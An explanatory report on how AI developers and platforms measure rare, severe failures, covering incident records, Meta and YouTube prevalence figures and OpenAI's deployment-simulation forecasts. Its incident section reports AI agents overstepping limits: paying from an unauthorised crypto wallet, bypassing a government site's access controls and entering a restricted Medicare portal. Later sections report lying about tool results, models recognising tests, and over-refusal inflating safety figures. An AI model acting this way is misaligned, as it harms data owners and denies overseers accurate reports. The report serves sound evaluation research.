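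Within this collection, popularity made little difference. The facts were ranked by how many people viewed the relevant Wikipedia pages and divided into ten groups. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell only from 91% in the least popular group to 82% in the most popular. The known share of the most popular group was below half for every model. But almost everything in the collection is fairly obscure, so the result is weak evidence about how obscure facts differ from famous ones.

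The models also tended to lack the same facts. When one model lacked a fact, a model from another family also lacked it in 76% to 99% of cases. Each model lacks most of the facts, so much of this overlap would occur by chance, but it exceeded chance by 4 to 22 percentage points. Switching to another of these models would therefore do little to help a user with an obscure question.

A model that doesn't know a fact may admit it, so gaps in knowledge don't always lead to harmful failures. Llama 3.1 admitted not knowing 51.5% of the facts it lacked in Arabic but only 5.0% of those it lacked in English. Its gaps in knowledge are similar in the two languages, so a user who asks in English is far more likely to receive a confident falsehood.

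Rare wording has a much smaller effect than rare facts. In *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, White and Arase (2026) took pairs of sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "Irene hired that man" and "Irene hired those man", and replaced some words with rarer ones, giving "Irene revitalized that procurator" and "Irene revitalized those procurator". They then checked whether four small open models still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 79.7% of the original pairs. Its accuracy fell to 72.5% with fairly common replacement words, probably because random substitutions make odd sentences. Using words that occur only once in 10 to 60 million words lowered it by another 1.7 points, to 70.8%.

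These results are consistent if failure depends on what a task requires. A model can know an obscure fact only by having learned it from its training text, whereas a grammatical rule is the same whatever words fill the sentence. A rare input made up of familiar parts, such as a common medical question in unusual phrasing, may therefore be no harder than an ordinary one.

Neither study measured harmful failures, and how often users send a message differs from how often similar text appears in training. Suicidal messages are a tiny share of traffic, but people have written a great deal about suicide, and developers train their models specifically to handle it. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of refusal rates across four categories, rarer categories had lower failure rates, and self-harm, the rarest, had the lowest.

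### Incident records

Incident records are another place to look for severe failures. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harm and near-harm, held about 1,360 incidents by mid-2026, and an OECD monitor gathers cases from the news. Developers also publish some cases. After a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public list of cases in which its agents (models that carry out tasks with software and the internet) had done things nobody authorised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the list by 16 October.

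In one case, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish its task. In another, which OpenAI labelled critical, a model got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data.

The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reported that a research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and that OpenAI told the responsible agency 84 days later, on 10 September. The model accessed both public and non-public files, according to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Kobie (2026)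 reported in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister said the company took "way too long" to reveal the breach.

The severity of such a case is hard to score. The breach appears to have done limited harm, but an agent that breaks into a government health system could do far more. Scoring the breach by its outcome would therefore give a lower severity than scoring it by what might have happened. The risk formula uses the average harm over many such breaches, which one case isn't enough to estimate.

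OpenAI's list also can't show how often agents misbehave, because it doesn't include the total number of runs. Nineteen cases would be about one in 53,000 if there were a million runs, or about one in 53 million if there were a billion. Some of the cases also arose in training or testing, where the tasks differ from those that customers set.

The numerator is uncertain too. By 26 September, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One incident can affect many organisations, so the warnings don't prove there were more than 100 incidents, but they suggest that the count of 19 is incomplete. Most of the listed cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. This cluster might reflect a bad period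 or a thorough search of old logs. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so the count could rise even if its agents were behaving better.

Counts of published incidents are also an unreliable way to compare companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathered 24 cases from public documents, 21 from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may only reflect how much detail each company chose to publish, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often.

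### How reporting can link rarity to severity

Incident records can show a link between rarity and severity where none exists. Suppose there are 100 kinds of failure, with 25 in each of four groups: common and severe, common and mild, rare and severe, rare and mild. Rarity and severity are then unrelated. People report severe failures because of the damage and common ones because many users run into them, but nobody reports failures that are both rare and mild. The record therefore contains 75 kinds of failure. All 25 of the rare ones are severe, compared with 25 of the 50 common ones, so rare failures appear twice as likely to be severe purely because of what people report. Statisticians call this effect Berkson's paradox.

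Leaving out repeated events also hides how common a severe failure is. Researchers found that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". That is reasonable if the purpose is to describe each type of problem once. But a list with one entry per type makes a severe failure that happened 1,000 times look as rare as one that happened once.

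Developers also decide what to include. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws wouldn't cover events like these and that voluntary disclosure has its limits. Better reports would help with some of these problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs and details of the tools an agent used, so that investigators can work out what caused an incident. To estimate a rate, investigators would also need to know how many comparable runs took place, what share anyone checked and how reliably the checks detect misbehaviour.

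Even a biased record proves that a failure can happen. An evaluator can recreate the situation, run the model in it several hundred times and measure the failure rate. Estimating how often the situation arises in use requires traffic data.

### The case that mild harms add up to more

The rare, severe cases could still matter less in total than the common, mild ones. As in the power-law example, they matter more only if frequency falls more slowly than severity rises.

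If the weights from Yu and colleagues' benchmark on teenagers' mental health (0.1, 0.4 and 1) applied to mild, moderate and severe distortion in the Claude data, severe cases would account for about 19% of the total harm from distorted beliefs, 13% for value judgements and 3% for actions. The more common, milder cases would account for most of the harm. This check is rough because the weights belong to a different kind of harm. Their tenfold range is also far below the thresholds of 22, 30 and 128, but they are an example of what experts chose when asked to put numbers on severity.

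Mild harms may also build on each other. Sharma and colleagues argue that a single instance of disempowerment can seem harmless but that repeated instances compound, because a person who acts on distorted beliefs ends up in circumstances those beliefs helped create. If ten mild episodes do more than ten times the harm of one, scoring the severity of each conversation separately will understate the total harm. The study examined conversations one at a time and didn't follow users, so it couldn't measure whether harms compound.

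At the study's rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 1.7 million mild cases of reality distortion and 76,000 severe ones daily. The mild cases would almost never appear in an incident database, because people rarely report a chatbot for agreeing too readily, so their absence from such records is not evidence that they are harmless.

However, many mild cases may do no harm. A user who asks whether to send a message, gets a sensible answer and sends it has lost nothing, yet the study's rating guide would still count some such exchanges as mild potential for distortion. Suppose only one in 20 mild cases of reality distortion does any harm, and that harm is one unit. Mild cases then average 0.05 units of harm, and severe cases outweigh them in total if they average more than about 1.1 units. If every mild case does one unit of harm, the threshold is 22 units.

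The disagreement therefore depends largely on the average harm of a mild case, which neither company has measured. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews, studies that follow people across several conversations, and randomised trials. To settle this question, such studies would have to include people whose conversations looked only slightly wrong, not just those whose conversations stood out.

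## Rarity and severity in content moderation

Chatbot companies have published only a few figures on how often harmful conversations occur, but social media companies have a much longer record. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported on rule-breaking content since May 2018, and YouTube's figures go back to the last quarter of 2017. Their moderators face a similar measurement problem, since nearly everything people see on these platforms is harmless and a few of the exceptions are very harmful.

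### Views, removals and user reports

The main measure is prevalence by views, the share of all content views that go to content breaking the platform's rules. Meta's 2019 *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares it to how regulators test air quality, by measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. Meta samples views and has people label the content, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to enter the sample as a post with one view.

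Prevalence includes content that moderators removed too late, content they wrongly left up and content nobody detected. A count of removals leaves out the last two, and it rises when detection improves, even if users behave no worse. Rosen (2019), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition*, reported that Facebook's removals of posts selling drugs rose from 841,000 in the first quarter of 2019 to 4.4 million in the third. Drug dealing on Facebook probably didn't grow fivefold in that time, and the share of these posts that Facebook found before any user reported them rose from 84.4% to 97.6%.

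Removal counts are the most widely available figures. Since September 2023, EU law has required the largest platforms to publish details of their moderation decisions (Molly Rose Foundation, *How effectively do social networks moderate suicide and self-harm content?*, 2025). Those records show what moderators did, but not how much harmful content people saw.

User reports have other gaps. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) notes that many harms are under-reported, that some users don't report content they were looking for, and that rare categories produce too few reports to monitor reliably. The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is. Until recently, users of Meta's platforms needed up to 20 clicks to flag illegal content, according to an EU official in CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting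 illicit posts easier* (2026).

Violating content can affect many people even when it makes up a low share of views. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who views 1,000 items sees one violating item on average. In a Meta survey, nearly one in five Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, and about 8% said they had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to *Meta users survey found 19% of young teens on Instagram report seeing* (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that most of the explicit images came through private messages.

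### Published rates

The table includes figures for the second quarter of 2026 from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), an Instagram figure from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and YouTube's equivalent measure, the violative view rate, from Google's *Transparency Report*.

| Content | Platform | Period | Share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic | Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
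| Violent and graphic | Instagram | Q2 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | Q2 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | Instagram | Q4 2025 | 0.09–0.11% |
| All violations except spam | YouTube | Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube's rate was 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017, so it fell by almost 90% in seven years. The rate combines every kind of violation, so it can't show whether the worst videos became rarer along with the rest. It also depends on YouTube's rules. When YouTube tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025, the rate rose slightly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

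The fullest figures for comparing mild and severe categories are older. They come from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), which covers Facebook in the last quarter of 2021. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the report.

| Category | Share of views | Items Meta acted on | Share found before a user report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 0.11–0.12% | 8.2 million | 58.8% |
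| Violent and graphic content | 0.03–0.04% | 25.2 million | 99.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.03–0.04% | 12.4 million | 96.6% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.03% | 27.3 million | 97.7% |
| Hate speech | 0.02–0.03% | 17.4 million | 95.9% |
| Terrorist propaganda | At most 0.05% | 7.7 million | 97.7% |
| Suicide and self-injury | At most 0.05% | 6.1 million | 98.8% |
| Child sexual exploitation | Not published | 19.8 million | 99.0% |

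### Upper limits for the gravest categories

Rosen, who oversaw this work at Meta, explained in 2019 that the most severe categories have only an upper limit because people rarely see such content. A sample of views therefore often contains too few violations for a reliable estimate, or none. If a simple random sample of 6,000 views contained no violations, for example, the reviewers could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.05%, but not whether it was just below that or a thousand times lower.

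The published limits therefore don't prove that the most severe content is the rarest. The limit for terrorist propaganda, 0.05%, is higher than the estimate for hate speech. Hate speech appeared in the samples often enough for Meta to publish a range, which is indirect evidence that terrorist propaganda is rarer. That inference holds if the samples for the two categories were similar in size and design, but even then we can't tell how much rarer terrorist propaganda is.

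This uncertainty affects comparisons of total harm. Meta's figure is consistent with terrorist propaganda receiving either 0.05% or 0.0005% of views. At 0.05%, it would do more total harm than bullying if each view were more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a view of bullying. At 0.0005%, each view would have to be more than about 230 times as harmful.

Among the categories with a published range, the more severe ones aren't clearly rarer. In 2021, incitement to violence received about as large a share of views as nudity. Bullying received a larger share than either, even though Meta counts only bullying that reviewers can recognise without knowing the context, according to the bullying page of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*.

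The 2021 figures include no prevalence for child sexual exploitation, arguably the gravest category. It isn't rare when measured by removals, as Meta acted on more of these items than items of hate speech. Meta removed 36 million in 2025, according to its *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2026), and acted on 33.2 million in the first half of 2026 alone, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). The increase could come from more abuse, more copies of the same images or better detection. Facebook's removals of this material also doubled during 2019, when the company improved its database for recognising known images.

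Some cases may also be missing from the count. After the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* investigation found advertisements for child sexual abuse material, Meta changed its records of more than a hundred ads it had already removed. The original records cited violations of its adult-content rules but did not mention children.

### How moderation makes severe content rarer

Meta measures prevalence after its moderators and automated systems have acted. Suppose that without moderation, bullying and terrorist propaganda would each receive 1,000 of every million views. If moderation prevented half of the bullying views and 98% of the terrorist propaganda views, the published rates would be 500 and 20 per million. Terrorist propaganda would look 25 times rarer than bullying, even though the two would be equally common without moderation.

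Severe content can therefore be rare because platforms work hardest to remove what they consider worst. In terms of the risk formula, prevalence by views is closer to frequency times failure rate than to frequency alone. Low prevalence could mean that few people post such content or that moderators catch most of it.

The share of items found before a user report gives some idea of where detection works well. A rate of 98.8% for suicide and self-injury means that Meta found 98.8% of the items it acted on before anyone reported them. The rate excludes items that nobody detected, so it doesn't measure how much of all such content Meta found.

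Removing a post also does little if most of its audience has already seen it. In *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025) studied public Facebook posts by news providers in English, Ukrainian and Russian. They used how quickly posts gained engagement, such as reactions, to predict how much more each removed post would have received. Removals prevented only 24–30% of the predicted engagement. The result may not apply to terrorist propaganda or abuse images, which automated systems can block sooner by matching them to known files.

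### Harm that views don't measure

The comparison with air pollution works best when each additional view does a similar amount of harm. But the bullying figure counts a view of a mild insult the same as a view of a message urging someone to kill themselves. A threat read by one person may ruin that person's life, while a gory video with a million views may upset many people slightly.

In sextortion, a blackmailer threatens to share someone's intimate images. Each threat might have only one viewer, so even a large number would barely change a prevalence figure. Meta (2026) announced in December that it had removed more than 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts in three months. In the last quarter of 2025, it also sent more than 660,000 reports of inappropriate interactions with children to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These interactions include adults soliciting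 images or trying to meet a child. The reports are not confirmed crimes, and several may concern the same child, but counting views would give little idea of their severity.

### Wrongful removals

Moderation also does harm when it removes content that breaks no rule. Someone may lose a business advertisement, a news report or a post asking for help. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated that 10–20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. The estimate excludes actions against large spam attacks.

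Meta now publishes a measure of these errors. As Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains, reviewers re-examine a sample of the items Meta acted on and calculate

**precision = items that really broke the rules / all items acted on**

Meta's precision, the share of its removals that were correct, was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. That rate is consistent with precision of about 90% because Meta removes less than 1% of all posts. If a platform removes 3 million items a day with 90% precision, 300,000 of those removals are wrong.

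Precision, like prevalence, does not measure severity. A wrongly deleted holiday photo and a wrongly deleted warning about a violent partner each count as one mistake. Precision also does not measure how much harmful content remains, so a platform that removed only the ten most obvious violations each day could have perfect precision.

### The trade-off since 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automated detection on illegal and high-severity content and rely more on user reports for less severe violations. It also switched off some error-prone systems and required more confidence before removing a post. Its estimated moderation mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March and had fallen by more than 75% by the next quarterly report.

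If severe violations cause most of the harm, this is a sensible way to divide the effort. But requiring more confidence before removal generally leaves more violating content online. Facebook's rate for violent and graphic content tripled in a year and a half:

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
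| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label the samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) also attributes a rise in that quarter to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes. The policy change therefore had a downside, but the published data don't separate it from the effects of news events and relabelling, or show whether the benefits outweighed it. The increase is about 1,400 views per million, whereas wrongful removals are counted in posts, so comparing them would require an estimate of the harm done by each.

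A watchdog's study of Facebook comments aimed at US lawmakers suggests that the effects may also be concentrated on particular people. Violent threats rose from 1,800 before Meta reduced moderation to 7,600 afterwards, and hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, according to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*. These are counts rather than rates, so more political comments overall could explain part of the rise.

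Meta's prevalence figures for early 2025 show no comparable jump in incitement to violence, but a jump of this size could easily be too small to appear in them. If each of the 5,800 additional threats were viewed 1,000 times, they would total 5.8 million views. Meta has about 3.5 billion users, and if each viewed 100 items a day, the threats would account for less than 0.002% of a single day's views.

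### Applying the evidence to language models

A chatbot developer can use the same basic method by sampling the responses users received after all safeguards were applied and estimating the share that did harm. For failures too rare to appear in the sample, the developer, too, can give only an upper limit on how often they occur.

Safeguards probably also affect rarity in model evaluation, because developers train models hardest to refuse the requests they consider most dangerous. Over-cautious models also make an error much like wrongful removal, such as refusing to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a drug. A developer that reports only harmful responses could improve its figures by making the model refuse more often.

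The rates of harmful content on social platforms don't apply to chatbots, because people write posts for an audience but ask chatbots for help in private, so the mix of content is different. A harmful post can spread to millions of people and draw complaints from strangers, while a harmful chatbot response usually has one reader, who may have asked for it and be pleased with it. A single flaw in a chatbot can still affect thousands of people, but through separately worded responses that a database of known images or text wouldn't catch.

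Views are the wrong unit for measuring harm from agents. When OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, the harm depended on which files it opened and what it did with them, not on how many people were watching.

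## Replaying real conversations to measure failure rates before release

A chatbot developer can estimate a new model's failure rate before release, whereas Meta can measure harmful content only after people have seen it. The developer has logs of what people wrote to its previous model and can have the new model respond to the same messages. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared such forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with what happened after release.

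### How the simulation works

1. OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, a portion known as the prefix, and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
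4. A grader model with fixed instructions checks each response for every known kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast for that kind.
5. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

This is direct sampling, so a request that makes up 1% of messages makes up about 1% of the sample, and the results need no reweighting. The forecast estimates one part of the risk formula, the sum of frequency times failure rate for one kind of failure, and leaves out severity.

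The new model writes only one response per conversation, so replaying could miss failures that build up over several exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried simulating more turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying details. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The team excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and traffic from the coding tool Codex and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

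### Forecasts and outcomes

The researchers tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate speech, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. People were already using the model by then, but the team didn't look at the real rates until the next day. They calculated the forecasts for the two older models in retrospect.

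The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One was OpenAI's existing test of "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The other was to assume that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the old one.

When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model had failed the test, so the test could not detect a change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead is much smaller, at 9 of 10 cases against 7. Across changes of every size, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

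Forecasting the rate itself is harder. This table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

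The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The least accurate was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation suggested that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts.

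Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was very slightly worse (p = 0.66). The score measures how improbable the real counts were under each forecast, which gives common behaviours far more weight. The simulation's advantage on lying about tools counted about 70 times as much as its advantage on extremism. A method could therefore score well while forecasting the rarest behaviours badly.

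Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Developers most need to know about the larger changes. But looking only at those behaviours favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of them, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change that much.

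The simulation did better than the challenging prompts at estimating rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as a confirmed result, because they corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation did better in 8 of 9.

The team knows of only one significant new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic it studied. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single, fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about when they ran the check.

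### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people send the new model different messages, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to prefixes from its own real conversations. The model and the mix of messages are then the same as in deployment, so apart from chance, any remaining difference comes from the environment. The whole error is the product of two ratios:

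**forecast / actual rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes / actual rate)**

The first bracketed ratio is the effect of changed messages, and the second is the effect of the environment. If one doubles the forecast and the other halves it, the forecast is correct only by chance.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated responses with different software from the live product's, a problem it has since fixed. Changed messages may have had little effect partly because these models were successive versions of one product, released a few months apart. The researchers warn that they haven't shown the method would cope with a sudden jump in what a model can do.

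Even under a single model, rates of misbehaviour drifted from week to week, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change from one model to the next. Some of the drift may come from updates OpenAI made to the models' instructions during deployment. Still, it suggests that developers should replay their most recent conversations rather than several months' worth.

OpenAI now uses the method routinely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that replays of GPT-5.5's conversations matched real rates to within a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. However, OpenAI could not fairly test the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5 three months earlier, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

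Those changes can matter more than the change of model. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that 56 in every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would break the harassment policy. In July, the forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6, yet OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it simulated both in the same way. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from the measurement. Comparing two models in the same simulation avoids this problem, but estimating risk requires the absolute rate. The forecasts also exclude the effect of OpenAI's filters, so users should see fewer violations than forecast.

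### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private logs, but they can use WildChat, the public collection from which Yu and colleagues took the frequencies of harmful requests. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, and their estimates of failure rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

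Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give more detail on where public chat data fails as a substitute. Across five OpenAI models, 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to work with tools, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when people mostly used chatbots for short exchanges. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

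A model's private reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake, but outsiders usually can't read it. In Williams and colleagues' test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. All these checks used OpenAI's models, and WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, so the public data may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well.

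### Replaying the work of agents

Conversations are easier to replay than the work of agents, which may run hundreds of commands that change files or contact other systems. If an unreleased model ran those commands on live systems, the test could cause the harm it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the tools' responses. The simulator can keep these responses realistic by consulting the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. It also has read-only access to network services.

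Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They showed a judge model one real session and one simulated session and asked it which was real. The judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

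Unlike the chat replays, these tests grade severity on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In the GPT-5.5 tests, 0.01% of sessions reached level 3 for both GPT-5.5 and its predecessor. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5 in simulation, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use. Level 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, never occurred in the tests of either model.

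### What a clean sample can rule out

A clean sample doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero, but it limits how high the rate could be. If each response fails with probability p, n independent responses contain no failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

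When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

**p ≈ 3/n**

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a sample of size n would have less than a 5% chance of containing no failures. Statisticians call this 95% upper limit the rule of three. The table applies it to a service with 2.5 billion messages a day, ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025.

| Responses checked, with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures per day at that rate |
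|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 7.5 million |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 75,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 7,500 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 250 |

The right-hand column is what the evidence leaves possible, not what anyone should expect. The true number could be zero in every row.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. To rule out such a rate with 95% confidence, OpenAI would need to simulate 30 million conversations without a failure. These figures are optimistic because the simulation regenerates only one response per conversation. If conversations average ten responses and the failure happens in just one, its rate is one in 100 million responses. A million replays would then have a 1% chance of including the failure,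 and ruling out that rate would take 300 million.

OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day.

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes many more responses than detecting it. The standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so an evaluator needs to find about 100 cases to bring the error down to 10%. For a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 responses, that means checking about 20 million. GPT-5.2's extremism rate of 0.9 per 100,000 corresponds to about two cases in the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled, so the fivefold rise under GPT-5.4 is uncertain.

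Behaviours that nobody has thought to look for are harder still to find. In their audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues assumed they would be certain to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and a 5% overall chance of missing any, which leaves 0.5% for each. To have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times, a behaviour must appear 20 times on average, or about once in 35,000 conversations. They found nothing new, but could easily have missed rarer behaviours.

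The rule of three also assumes that the grader catches every failure and that the sample resembles the traffic of interest. OpenAI's sample excludes temporary chats, API traffic and people who opted out of sharing their data. Someone planning a crime might well use a temporary chat or the API, or opt out, and replaying more of the remaining conversations wouldn't reveal what such people ask. For rare failures within the sampled traffic, Williams and colleagues suggest picking risky conversations more often and then correcting for the bias this introduces.

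### Representative and adversarial tests

Replay measures how often a model fails in ordinary use, while an adversarial prompt set measures how often it fails on inputs chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. The ratio between the two rates varies by type of content. GPT-5.4's failure rate on those prompts was about 60 times its rate in ordinary use for sexual content, 330 times for harassment and more than 1,200 times for violence.

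The two kinds of test can also give conflicting results about whether a model has improved. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on challenging prompts about non-violent crime fell from 7.7% to zero, while the real rate fell only from about 13 to 11 per 100,000, possibly because a developer can correct the known failures in a fixed test set without correcting similar ones elsewhere. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content than for GPT-5.5, but the challenging prompts showed practically no change.

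Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a session came from a test or real use, it labelled 99–100% of sessions from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. OpenAI's challenging prompts come from real conversations, so this problem should affect them less than it affects invented scenarios.

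Replay has clear advantages for estimating how often common failures happen. But a replay of a million conversations would almost certainly not include a request that arrives once in a billion messages, so an evaluator has to write such a request and test the model on it directly.

Adversarial tests can also imitate someone who keeps trying to get unsafe help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that read the model's responses and change their approach over several turns. If an attacker has several attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. A model that resists each attempt 99% of the time would withstand 100 independent attempts only 37% of the time. Replayed conversations can't test resistance to persistent attackers well, because any attacks in them were aimed at the old model and don't adapt to the new one.

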